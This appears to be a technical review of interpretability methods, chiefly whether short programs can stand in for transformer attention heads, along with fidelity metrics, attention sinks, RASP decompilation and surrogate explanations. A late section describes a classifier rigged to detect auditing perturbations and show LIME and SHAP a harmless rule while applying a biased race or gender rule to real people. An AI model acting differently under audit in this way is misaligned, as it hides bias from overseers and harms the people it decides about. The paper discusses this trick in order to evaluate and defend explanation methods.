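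AT2 uses attention weights as inputs to a fitted model, so the weights do not have to be importance scores themselves. It can ignore a head that mostly attends to an attention sink and give a negative coefficient to a head whose attention tends to fall on unhelpful tokens. But each coefficient is fixed, so AT2 cannot account for a head whose attention falls on tokens that support the prediction in one text and oppose it in another.

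The explanation is now a surrogate, so like any surrogate it needs testing on new kinds of input. A head may also get a large coefficient only because it attends to the same tokens as another head that affects the output. AT2 could then identify the right tokens but credit a head that the model doesn't need. Checking for this would require ablating the heads themselves.

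## How closely can short programs reproduce attention heads?

Short Python programs can predict most of the attention in three language models, and the models still work when such programs replace a quarter of their heads. This is good evidence that many heads follow simple patterns, but much weaker evidence that the programs explain what those heads contribute, because two of the models do about as well on question-answering tests when the same heads are deleted instead of replaced.

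### Writing a program for a head

To get a program for a head, Hayes and colleagues prompt a second language model (Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o) with several TinyStories sentences and a sample of the head's weights on them, sorted into four bands from highest to lowest. The prompt suggests looking for grammatical patterns and positional ones, such as attention to the previous token. It also includes helper functions that split text into tokens, match the tokens to a grammar parser's words and make each row sum to 1. After one revision, the researchers add each program to a shared library, then assign each head the library program with the highest IoU.

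The paper's sample prompt describes a head in GPT-2's first layer in which nearly every token attends to itself. In a sentence that ends "Lily said with a smile.", the word "smile" gives itself a weight of 0.993 and the full stop gives itself 0.968. A program for this head could be very short:

```python
def predict_attention_map(sentence):
    tokens = gpt2_tokenize(sentence)
    return tokens, np.eye(len(tokens))
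```

The last line returns a table with 1 for each token's attention to itself and 0 everywhere else. Based on the weights in the prompt, this program would misplace about 1% of the attention in that sentence, giving an IoU of 0.98.

*Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, by Hayes, Andreas and Li, presents three more elaborate programs from an earlier stage of the project. One parses the sentence and makes each word attend equally to the words it depends on and the words that depend on it. In "the film dragged", for example, "film" attends equally to "the" and "dragged". Another makes each token attend equally to all later punctuation marks. Both programs make tokens attend to later ones, so they could describe heads in BERT but not in GPT-2, which doesn't allow this. In August 2025 the project's list of open questions included whether a head does the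 same thing in all types of sentence.

### How well the programs fit

The table gives the average IoU for the three models that can attend only to current and earlier tokens. A head's "own" program is the one the language model wrote after seeing that head's attention.

| Model | Heads | Best program (main text) | Best program (appendix) | Own program | Heads that another head's program fits best |
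|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 95.8% |
| TinyLlama | 704 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 99.9% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 0.79 | – | – | – |

The main text and the appendix give different figures for the best programs. The abstract's average of "above 75%" fits the main text, whose figures average 76% if every head counts equally. The appendix's lower figures for GPT-2 and TinyLlama would reduce that average to 72%. They would also raise the minimum share of misplaced attention from 18% to 24% in GPT-2 and from 15% to 20% in TinyLlama. With either set of figures, the programs predict most of the attention, but differences of a few points between models deserve little weight.

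Averages also hide a wide spread. The best matches reach an IoU of 0.99, while a substantial fraction of heads stay below 0.60.

Llama-3B has the highest average, yet Hayes and colleagues describe its scores as "generally moderate" and contrast them with the high-confidence matches in GPT-2. A few programs recur across nearly all of its layers. The researchers also report that many tokens attend mainly to the first token, with occasional exceptions. A program that always picks the first token would match Llama-3B's average on any head that gives that token 88% of its attention. The high average may therefore mainly reflect how repetitive Llama-3B's attention is. A head's usefulness may depend on the exceptions, which a program can miss with little effect on its score.

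Most BERT heads have low scores, and the good matches are scattered across layers. Hayes and colleagues suggest that BERT needs more varied attention because it learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. The task is also harder for the programs because a token in BERT can attend to the whole sentence, which gives a program about twice as many positions to choose from as in GPT-2.

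### Most heads get a program written for another head

Only six of GPT-2's heads, and one of TinyLlama's, got the program that the language model had written for them. For TinyLlama, this is about what chance would produce. If each head drew a program at random from a library of 1,000, an average of 0.7 of the 704 heads would draw their own. In GPT-2, chance would give 0.1 heads, so seeing a head's attention helped the language model a little more there. (The abstract puts the library at fewer than 1,000 programs and the main text counts 1,664, but the comparison is similar at either size.)

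The language model usually failed to work out a head's pattern from the examples. The good scores come mostly from searching a large library, so a program that matches a head well may include rules the head doesn't follow. Suppose the language model writes a program in which verbs attend to their subjects and every other token attends to the first token. That program might be the best match for a head that ignores grammar, simply because the head usually attends to the first token. Someone reading the code would then wrongly conclude that the head finds subjects. Deleting the line about verbs and scoring the program again would reveal the mistake.

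However, the programs do predict attention in sentences that the language model had not seen, which counts in their favour regardless of why they were proposed. Heads that share a program may also belong to a real family with similar behaviour. But the researchers use held-out sentences to choose among the programs, and the highest of many scores tends to be slightly too high unless they recalculate it on fresh sentences.

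### Replacing heads in a running model

To test whether the programs preserve a model's behaviour, Hayes and colleagues replaced attention heads with them in descending order of IoU. The first quarter of heads replaced (36 in GPT-2, 176 in TinyLlama and 168 in Llama-3B) were therefore those whose attention is easiest to predict. Replacing them raised perplexity by 16% on average across the three models.

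Programs with a higher IoU caused smaller increases in perplexity. This could be because a close match preserves a head's contribution, or because the most predictable heads are the least important.

The researchers then tested the altered models on six sets of multiple-choice questions and found that accuracy fell little when few heads were replaced. For comparison, they gave each replaced head a random program from a different category. The table shows accuracy when a quarter of the heads had these wrong-category programs, averaged over three random draws.

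| Benchmark | Task | Guessing | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | Llama-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Continue a description | 25% | 26.8% | 28.7% | 27.7% |
| PIQA | Choose a practical method | 50% | 56.3% | 48.0% | 48.3% |
| SciQ | Answer science questions | 25% | 38.5% | 25.5% | 32.3% |
| ARC-Easy | Answer school science questions | 25% | 31.0% | 25.5% | 25.7% |
| Social IQA | Interpret social situations | 33% | 37.0% | 36.2% | 36.8% |
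| COPA | Choose a cause or an effect | 50% | 52.7% | 55.3% | 52.3% |

TinyLlama and Llama-3B scored close to chance on almost every benchmark. The models clearly do not work well with arbitrary attention patterns in these heads, so the matching programs must capture part of what these heads do.

The matching programs may capture only that the heads should do very little. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to an attention sink whose value vector is close to zero. A program that sends all this attention to the previous word makes the head copy a full-sized value vector at every position, which could drown out useful information from other heads. A program that picks the sink avoids this damage, but so does deleting the head. The wrong-category test therefore cannot show that the matching programs reproduce anything useful.

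The categories are not clearly separate either. Hayes and colleagues set a limit of 0.4 on the IoU between the average patterns of any two categories, and all three models exceed it. A program from the wrong category may therefore resemble the right one, which would tend to make the comparison understate the harm that wrong-category programs do. This overlap does not undermine the finding that they do harm, but it does count against treating the categories as distinct functions.

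Deletion is a better comparison. Deleting the same heads in the same order gave benchmark results nearly indistinguishable from those with programs until about half of the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Hayes and colleagues suspect that many of these heads are attention sinks. They also say that the slight improvements at low replacement levels may resemble the effect of pruning, where removing unneeded parts leaves a network no worse or even better.

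Beyond those points, the models with programs did better than the models with deleted heads. This is the best evidence that the programs preserve some of what the heads do. The researchers report no comparable overlap for Llama-3B, so the evidence is stronger for it than for the other two models.

### Do the programs capture what 30–40% of heads do?

Hayes and colleagues replaced up to 30–40% of heads without losing performance on the benchmarks. They conclude that their method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of that many heads.

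The deletion results do not support this conclusion for GPT-2. In that model, 30–40% of the heads is 43 to 58 heads, and deleting heads worked about as well as replacing them for roughly the first 72. For TinyLlama, most of the 30–40% range is also within or close to the range where deletion and replacement gave the same results. Preserving accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a program captures a head's function, because a program that outputs nothing can preserve accuracy too.

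A more informative score would compare replacing heads with programs to deleting them. For example, if deleting some heads raised a model's perplexity from 20 to 30, but replacing them with programs raised it only to 22, the programs would prevent 80% of the increase. If deletion raised perplexity only to 22.2, they would prevent just 9% of the increase, even though replacement would still raise perplexity by 10%.

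The heads in the 30–40% need not all be dispensable. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that, on average across 14 models, including Llama-3.2-3B, they could set just over 12% of heads to zero while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, within 1% of the original. They chose the heads separately for each input, so a head set to zero on one question could be kept on the next.

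The 12% figure is far below 30–40%, but the standard behind it was also stricter. Even averaged over the six benchmarks, Hayes and colleagues' accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so their tests could easily miss a small loss. The gap may reflect how much loss each study could detect, as well as any help from the programs.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also compared 12 ways of identifying inactive heads. Selecting heads whose outputs were small compared with others in the same layer worked best in eight models and was among the top three methods in 13. Looking only for heavy attention to the first token missed more than 7% of the inactive heads on average. Some heads attend to several tokens in a text but still output almost nothing, because those tokens all have small value vectors. A program could closely match such a head's varied attention, but replacing the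 head would be harmless anyway because it has no noticeable effect on that text.

A head's importance can also vary with the type of text. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe earlier work on Llama-2-7B in which the effect of deleting a head depended on whether the input was text from Wikipedia or code from GitHub. A program that does well on children's stories might therefore fail on code, where the head has a larger effect.

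Programs may do better than deletion even if they don't respond to the sentence. A fixed attention pattern could also do better, because the head still copies the network's own value vectors. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (*How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, 2022) tested fixed patterns in BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They averaged each head's attention matrix over many texts and used the same average for every input. They then froze the network and trained a small classifier on its vectors for each of six tasks.

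Replacing every head lowered performance by 8% on average relative to the original models. Replacing half of them lowered it little or not at all, and sometimes improved it. The table compares ways of replacing every head in the smaller RoBERTa model. Scores are accuracy for SST-2 and MNLI, a correlation coefficient for CoLA and F1 for the rest.

| Task | Original attention | Fixed average | Each token attends only to itself | Heads deleted |
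|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge grammar (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Spot paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Judge film reviews (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Find names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Label parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The fixed average contained no information about the sentence being read, but it recovered most of the performance lost to deletion on finding names. On grammar, it recovered only about half. These results may be too favourable to fixed patterns, because the classifier could adapt to the altered network, whereas Hayes and colleagues inserted their programs without retraining. Still, a program that analyses grammar should outperform a fixed average before anyone concludes that the analysis is useful. Hayes and colleagues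 do not report this comparison.

Hassid and colleagues also noticed that about 90% of the fixed patterns gave heavy weight to the token itself or its neighbours, and that about 40% put most of their weight on special tokens. This does not contradict BERT's low IoUs, because a surrogate can misplace much of a head's attention without affecting performance on the final task.

The evidence supports the claim that programs can supply the attention weights for 30–40% of heads without a detectable loss on six short benchmarks, which is narrower than the claim about function. Hayes and colleagues see a reason to describe even the unnecessary heads, because these may reveal features that predict how a model will generalise. A good description of a head's attention would then be useful, but it still would not describe the head's contribution.

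### Programs that come from the network itself

Other researchers have obtained programs more closely connected to the network's computation. Many of these programs start from RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. Its *select* operation checks every pair of positions against a condition, such as "the key is one position before the query", and returns a table of ones and zeros in place of attention weights. *Aggregate* then averages the values at the selected positions. A RASP program therefore specifies both where a head attends and what it copies.

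Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained transformers that can be converted into RASP-like Python code. Each head could read only one named variable for its queries, one for its keys and one for its values, and each token had to attend to a single position. Each component wrote its output to a separate location, so outputs could not mix. The resulting program is functionally identical to the network, so its fidelity is perfect by construction.

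On short inputs, the restricted models exceeded 99% accuracy on five of seven tasks, including sorting and reversing a list, but reached only 76% when listing tokens by frequency. Ordinary transformers, without these restrictions, were more accurate on most tasks, and by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

An exact program can also be hard to understand. A model that sorted lists of up to eight tokens was converted into about 300 lines of Python, not counting the final classifier's weights. One of its heads attended to a "1" at early positions and a "4" at later ones, which is a rule of thumb rather than a general sorting method. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that larger programs may be complicated and unintuitive. By contrast, people can often understand Hayes and colleagues' programs at a glance, but nothing ensures that their steps match the network's.

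*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracted programs from small transformers with ordinary architectures and training. The researchers multiplied each network's query, key and embedding matrices together to get tables of how strongly each token or position attends to each other one. The resulting program matches the network exactly if a simplified version of the network's normalisation steps is accurate, but it may be enormous. One model that found the most frequent character in a string became a program of 16,201,616 lines. Removing parts that had little effect on the output left three lines, which average the tokens to get the frequency of each character and then output the most frequent one.

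The program for a model that copied strings without repeated characters had two main steps. The first recorded which token came before each position. The second found the position after the current token in the original string and copied the token there. For example, when copying "c a b", after the model writes "c", it finds the position preceded by "c" and writes "a".

Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the shortened program gave the same answer as the model at every scored position for at least 90% of inputs. They trained the models on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Extraction worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which models generalised to the longer inputs, and for nine of 14 simple artificial languages. It failed for every task and language on which they did not generalise. This criterion still measures fidelity,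 but the programs are derived from the network's weights, so there is more reason to think their intermediate steps are the network's own. It is not yet known whether the method works on a language model.

In GPT-2 small, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, took a more limited approach. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few "features", to describe what enters and leaves each head. They then searched for rules such as "if 'If' appears earlier and the current word is 'then', this output feature switches on". Each rule depends on two scores:

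$$\text{attention score}=d_q^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K d_k,\qquad \text{value score}=d_k^{\top}W_V^{\top}u$$

Here *d_q* and *d_k* are input features at the current and earlier positions, *u* is the output feature, and the *W* matrices are the head's query, key and value matrices. The attention score measures how strongly the current feature makes the head attend to the earlier one. The value score measures how much the earlier feature then raises the output feature.

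A program that predicts attention weights lacks the second score, the value score. For example, one output feature in the first layer switches on at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://". The pair has an attention score of 0.079, and "://" has a value score of 0.119. If "twitter" also appears, it attracts more attention (0.097) but has a value score of −0.007, so it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. A program could correctly predict that "com" attends to "twitter" without showing that this attention suppresses the feature. Over a quarter of the features in the first layer had a rule of this kind.

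About 100 simple "if this appears before that" rules were enough to describe most features well, although the approximation was worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy, however, because Friedman and colleagues used the rules only to predict whether a feature was active, and tested them on its strongest examples and on random text in which it was inactive. Random text rarely contains near misses, such as a web address with "twitter" in it, so a rule that wrongly included them would score only slightly lower.

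## Why can a surrogate match the attention weights and miss what the head does?

Similarity scores such as IoU don't account for a head's value vectors, so a surrogate can match nearly all of the attention weights and still miss the head's entire output. It can also match the weights by following a rule that fails on other kinds of text, or match them everywhere except on the few inputs where the head matters.

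### Similarity counts attention that carries nothing

Suppose a head computing its output for a name can attend to the first token, "the" and the name itself. The first token, which is an attention sink, and "the" both have zero value vectors, while the name has the value vector *v*. The table shows invented weights for the head and two surrogates.

| | First token | "the" | Name | IoU | TVD | Output |
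|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | | | 0.05*v* |
| Surrogate A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.905 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Surrogate B | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05*v* |

For A, the minima sum to 0.95 and the maxima to 1.05, which gives an excellent IoU of about 0.90. But A drops the only position that contributes anything, so substituting A has the same effect as deleting the head. B misplaces 90% of the attention, but it only moves that attention from one zero vector to another, so it reproduces the head's output exactly.

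Real sinks come close to this. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes setting the first token's value vector to zero in heads that gave this token more than 75% of their attention, and concludes that the vector carries no useful information in those heads. However, *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that sinks' value vectors are short rather than zero and point in an unusual direction. If the sink has a weight of 0.95 and the name has 0.05, the sink contributes less than the name only if its value vector is less than a nineteenth as long as the name's.

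Even a larger contribution from the sink may carry little information about the text. In a model that reads from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself, so its value vector is the same in every text that starts with that token. The sink therefore adds a nearly constant vector, and the part of the output that depends on the name still comes from the 5%.

### How much error a similarity score allows

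Let *a* be a row of the head's weights, *b* the surrogate's version and *f_j* the value vector at position *j* after multiplication by the head's output matrix. The error in the head's output is the sum of (*a_j* − *b_j*)*f_j*. Both rows sum to 1, so the positive differences add up to the TVD, *T*, and the negative ones to −*T*. Dividing each group by its total turns it into a weighted average:

$$\sum_j(a_j-b_j)f_j=T\,(\mu_{\text{under}}-\mu_{\text{over}})$$

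Here *μ*_under is the average value vector at positions that get too little attention from the surrogate, and *μ*_over is the average at positions that get too much. Two averages of a set of vectors can't be further apart than the two most distant vectors in the set. If *D* is that largest distance, then for a single row

$$\text{error}\le T\,D=\frac{1-\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}}\,D$$

Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*, prove this for surrogates that keep a head's *k* largest weights and rescale them to sum to 1. *Refinement Symmetry in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) uses the same argument in a more general setting. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, gives a simpler bound on the error of 2*BT*, where *B* is the length of the longest value vector. That bound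 is never tighter, because two vectors of length *B* or less are at most 2*B* apart. If all the value vectors are identical, *D* is zero and no change in the weights can affect the output, but Chedid's bound still allows for an error.

For surrogate A, the bound is 5% of the length of *v*, which equals A's actual error. This error is small in absolute terms but as large as the output A was supposed to reproduce. For surrogate B, the bound is 90% of the length of *v*, although the actual error is zero.

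For another head, the same IoU can correspond to a much smaller error relative to the output. Suppose a head gives 95% of its attention to the previous token, whose value vector has length 1, and no other value vector is longer. The output then has a length of at least 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A surrogate with an IoU of 0.905 has a TVD of 0.05, and no two value vectors are more than 2 apart, so its error is at most 0.05 × 2 = 0.10. That is at most 11% of the output's length, compared with 100% for A.

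Similarity is therefore informative when a head attends mostly to positions with full-sized value vectors that do not cancel out, and nearly uninformative when it attends mostly to a sink. In either case, the bound covers only the head's output. Later layers may amplify a small error in that output or be unaffected by a large one.

### Different weights can give the same output

Different attention weights can give a head the same output, even when no value vector is zero. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved this in *On Identifiability in Transformers* for texts with more tokens than a value vector has entries.

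Suppose a head gives *n* tokens the attention weights *a*, and the tokens' value vectors, each with *d* entries, are the rows of a matrix *V*. The head's output is the weighted sum *aV*. Adding a row of changes *x* to the weights leaves the output the same if *xV* = 0, which is *d* equations in *n* unknowns. The new weights still sum to 1 if the entries of *x* sum to 0, which is one more equation. The weights can therefore change in at least *n* − *d* − 1 independent directions without affecting the output. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them all positive. In BERT, *d* is 64, so a text of 128 tokens has at least 63 such directions.

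The smallest example has three tokens with one-entry value vectors of 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 1, but their IoU is 0.43. The proof does not guarantee that alternatives will differ this much. If a head gives nearly all its attention to one position, the other weights are tiny, and most changes would soon make one of them negative.

Some attention has no effect on the head's output, so a low IoU does not prove that a surrogate fails. This is also another reason to distrust a high IoU, because matching that attention can raise the score. Brunner and colleagues removed the part of the weights that has no effect and called the rest effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, the heavy attention to separator tokens largely disappeared.

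However, effective attention does not detect every sink. For texts of fewer than 64 tokens, it was identical to raw attention, because a tiny value vector is not zero and short texts usually have no other vectors that could cancel its effect exactly.

In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues object that Brunner and colleagues ignored how a head produces its weights. The head has to compute them from queries and keys of limited size, which rules out some alternative weights, though they agree that the weights can still be non-unique. This constraint limits what the head itself could have done, but it doesn't limit a surrogate, because a Python program can return any table of weights.

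Naim and Asher (2024) defend attention as explanation in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* and propose a variant called efficient attention. They say that it removes the part of the weights that has no effect and always leaves a valid set of attention weights. The results sum to 1, but some can be negative. With the values 0, 1 and 2 from the example above, weights of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) become (0.82, 0.33, −0.15). Efficient attention would also add little as a way to score surrogates, because two rows have the same efficient attention exactly when they give the same output, and comparing the outputs is simpler.

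### The program may follow the wrong cue

Two rules that agree on all the test sentences get the same similarity score. In simple stories, the subject of a verb is often the word just before it, as in "Then Lily smiled." Suppose that in one head, every verb gives 90% of its attention to its subject and 10% to the first token, while all other tokens attend only to the first token. A surrogate program follows the same rule, except that its verbs attend to the previous token instead of the subject.

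Suppose one token in six is a verb, and that in stories the subject comes just before the verb 95% of the time. The program misplaces 90% of the attention for the remaining 5% of verbs. Its mean TVD is 1/6 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0075, which gives an IoU of 0.985. Testing the program on more stories would not reveal the problem.

Contracts contain more sentences like "The party named in the schedules pays", where the subject is "party" but the word before the verb is "schedules". If the subject comes just before the verb only 40% of the time, the program chooses the wrong word for 60% of verbs. Its IoU is still 0.83, higher than the average that Hayes and colleagues report for Llama-3B, because most tokens are not verbs. To expose the error, a researcher would have to write sentences in which the subject is not the word before the verb, and score only the verbs. Each wrong verb would get an IoU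 of 0.05.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues deliberately created a similar ambiguity in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). They studied 79 small transformers trained to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the model has to move "does" to the front. In every training sentence, the main clause's auxiliary verb was also the first auxiliary, so a model could learn to move either the main auxiliary or the first one. These rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does". All 79 models were perfect on the familiar type of sentence, but they split into two groups on the new type. If a head attended to the main auxiliary, a program that attended to the first auxiliary would match it on every familiar sentence.

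### Averages can hide the inputs that matter

Some heads do almost nothing on most inputs. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on character sequences in which three of the possible characters were triggers. Each trigger was always followed by a copy of the character before it. The model's only head attended to the first token almost everywhere, but at a trigger it attended to the preceding character.

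Suppose a head like this meets a trigger once in 50 tokens, much less often than in the experiment. A program that always attends to the first token would have a mean TVD of 0.02 and an IoU of 0.96. But it would be wrong at every trigger, and triggers are the only places where the head contributes much.

The same can happen in a large model. For example, Guo and colleagues found that the Llama-2-7B head mentioned earlier is active on GitHub code but dormant on Wikipedia.

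Choosing the best of many programs makes a high score even less reliable, for two reasons. The first is that the top program may owe part of its score to chance. If 1,000 equally good programs had independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest score would be about 0.03 too high on average. The inflation is probably smaller in practice, because researchers usually score all the programs on the same sentences, so the errors tend to be correlated.

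The search also favours programs that match the largest weights. In the earlier example of the name, a surrogate C with weights (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) would reproduce the head's output exactly, but its IoU would be only 0.74. A search by IoU would choose A instead, which reproduces none of the output. A larger library is more likely to contain a program like A for the search to choose.

### What a good match does establish

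A high IoU on new sentences shows that a program can predict where most of a head's attention goes on text of that kind. It also limits the absolute error in the head's output, which may help explain why Hayes and colleagues found that programs with a higher IoU increased perplexity less. When they inserted programs from the wrong category, replacing only 5–10% of the heads raised perplexity by more than 1,000%.

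Their perplexity results are also stronger evidence for the programs than their question-answering results. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deleting heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs did, at every share of heads they tested. Programs that only reproduced the damage of deletion, like surrogate A, would not produce this difference. In TinyLlama, the two methods gave the same results until about a quarter of the heads had been deleted or replaced.

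Attention patterns can even help predict what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and proper nesting, or had neither. They then tested whether each model had learned the equal-numbers rule or the nesting rule, using strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers but is not properly nested.

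To predict which models would follow the nesting rule on new strings, the researchers looked only at the models' attention on familiar strings. They searched for heads that separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the rule on the new strings. The method missed 32% of the models that followed the rule.

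The prediction was also better than chance for models with a combination of depth and regularisation that the researchers had left out when fitting their predictors. Given one model that followed the nesting rule and one that did not, a predictor based on the presence of such a head ranked them correctly 73% of the time, compared with 54% for one based only on the training settings. But for combinations the researchers had included, the training settings alone were the better predictor, at 95% against 85%.

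Some of these heads worked against the rule their presence predicted. When Li and colleagues made all attention uniform, models with heads that always gave more attention to the violating positions became worse at applying the nesting rule. Models with another type of head, whose attention depended on how the string ended, became better. In the question task, models with a head that attended to the main auxiliary were more likely to follow the main-clause rule (about 76%, against 40% of those without one, calculated from the reported figures), but ablating those heads changed the models' behaviour by less than a percentage point.

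A description of attention can therefore be useful without identifying a cause. But Li and colleagues had many trained models with known behaviour to learn from, which nobody has for a single large language model, and they used the networks' real attention rather than a surrogate's. In the question task, they counted a head as attending to the main auxiliary if it usually gave that word more than 20% of its attention. A surrogate could hide this pattern by moving 20% of the row's attention away from the auxiliary and still have an IoU of 0.67 in that row.

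### Scores that would reflect the head's output

The scores in this part are proposals, which Hayes and colleagues did not test on their programs. The most direct one compares the head's outputs instead of its weights:

$$E=\frac{\sum_i\big\|\sum_j(A_{ij}-\hat A_{ij})f_j\big\|^2}{\sum_i\big\|\sum_j A_{ij}f_j\big\|^2}$$

This value-weighted error is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for deleting the head, so deletion is the baseline. But if an attention sink adds a nearly constant vector, a surrogate that reproduced only that constant could still have a low error. Dividing instead by the variation around the head's average output would fix this and make the error equal to 1 minus R squared.

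A simpler proposal is to calculate IoU without the sink's column. The table applies both scores to the example of the name.

| Surrogate | Weights | IoU | IoU without the first token | Value-weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 0.905 | 0 | 1 |
| B | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C | (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0 |

Removing the sink shows that A fails, but B and C still get low scores for attending to "the", even though attending to it does no harm here. Only the value-weighted error ranks all three correctly.

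Removing the sink would also be a mistake for some heads. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, examined DINOv2-G, an image transformer. Some of its sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and sent the same information to every position. Leaving the second kind out of the score would ignore most of what the head does. The two kinds look alike in a table of attention weights, so it is worth checking the length of a sink's value vector before removing it.

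Researchers could also report the value-weighted error separately for each type of text and for the tokens where the head's output is largest. In the trigger example, a program that always attends to the first token would then clearly fail, despite its IoU of 0.96.

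## Do models that give the same outputs rely on the same inputs?

Two models can agree on almost every output while relying on different inputs, and the agreement score does not measure this difference. This applies to simple surrogates that imitate a network and to open language models that researchers study in place of commercial ones.

### How a surrogate can use the wrong feature

Suppose a bank's network uses only one input, whether an applicant has missed a payment, and refuses a loan to anyone who has. A surrogate refuses anyone who lives in the north of the city. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 applicants.

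| Missed a payment | Lives in the north | Applicants | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 480 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Yes | No | 20 | Refuse | Accept |
| No | Yes | 20 | Accept | Refuse |
| No | No | 480 | Accept | Accept |

The two features have a correlation of 0.92, and the surrogate agrees with the network on 96% of applicants. But changing an applicant's payment record would always change the network's decision but never the surrogate's. In a city where missed payments were equally common in the north and the south, agreement would fall to 50%.

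If the surrogate had access to payment records, fitting it to the network's decisions would lead it to use them, because they give 100% agreement. A surrogate is more likely to use the wrong feature when its data lacks the right one, or when it is too simple to capture how the network uses the right one. For example, if a network's risk score falls steeply with age until 30 and then levels off, a linear surrogate can't follow that curve. Any feature correlated with the surrogate's errors can then improve the fit, even if the network never uses that feature.

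COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. The linear model therefore could not establish which inputs COMPAS uses, though this doesn't clear COMPAS of bias.

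### A classifier that deceives its surrogates

A developer can also make a surrogate pick the wrong feature. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack and colleagues exploited the fact that both methods explain a classifier by running it on altered copies of an input, which often look unlike real data. For example, altering one feature at a time can produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

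Their classifier uses a detector to judge whether a case looks real, then applies a biased rule if it does and a harmless rule otherwise. They built such classifiers for data on COMPAS defendants, crime in US communities and German credit applicants. The biased rules used only race or gender, while the harmless ones used a feature unrelated to either. Real people would therefore get biased decisions, but LIME and SHAP would mostly get outputs from the harmless rule and could report its feature as the important one.

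LIME's own fidelity score would not expose this, because Ribeiro and colleagues suggested computing it on the altered copies, where the classifier does follow the harmless rule. Comparing the surrogate with the classifier on real cases would be a better check, because the harmless feature would predict the classifier's decisions badly there. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* proposes a more elaborate defence that looks for outputs that are unusual given the classifier's outputs on similar inputs.

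Like Pruthi and colleagues' manipulated attention, this attack requires a developer who wants to hide which inputs the model uses. It shows that an auditor cannot rely on LIME or SHAP alone in such cases, but it does not show that these methods give similarly misleading explanations of ordinary classifiers.

### Should people explain a model by imitating it?

Rudin concludes more broadly that people should stop using black boxes with separate explanations for high-stakes decisions. Rudin argues that such explanations "must be wrong" somewhere, because if a surrogate matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. If a surrogate agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and users can't tell which ones. Even a surrogate that agreed almost everywhere might use completely different features. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries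 of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

Rudin proposes instead using a model that people can read directly. She describes one that predicts re-arrest from three rules about age and past crimes, and reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS. Where such a model exists, the case for using it is strong. Rudin hopes that equally accurate readable models can be found for most applications, but they are much harder to build for language or images.

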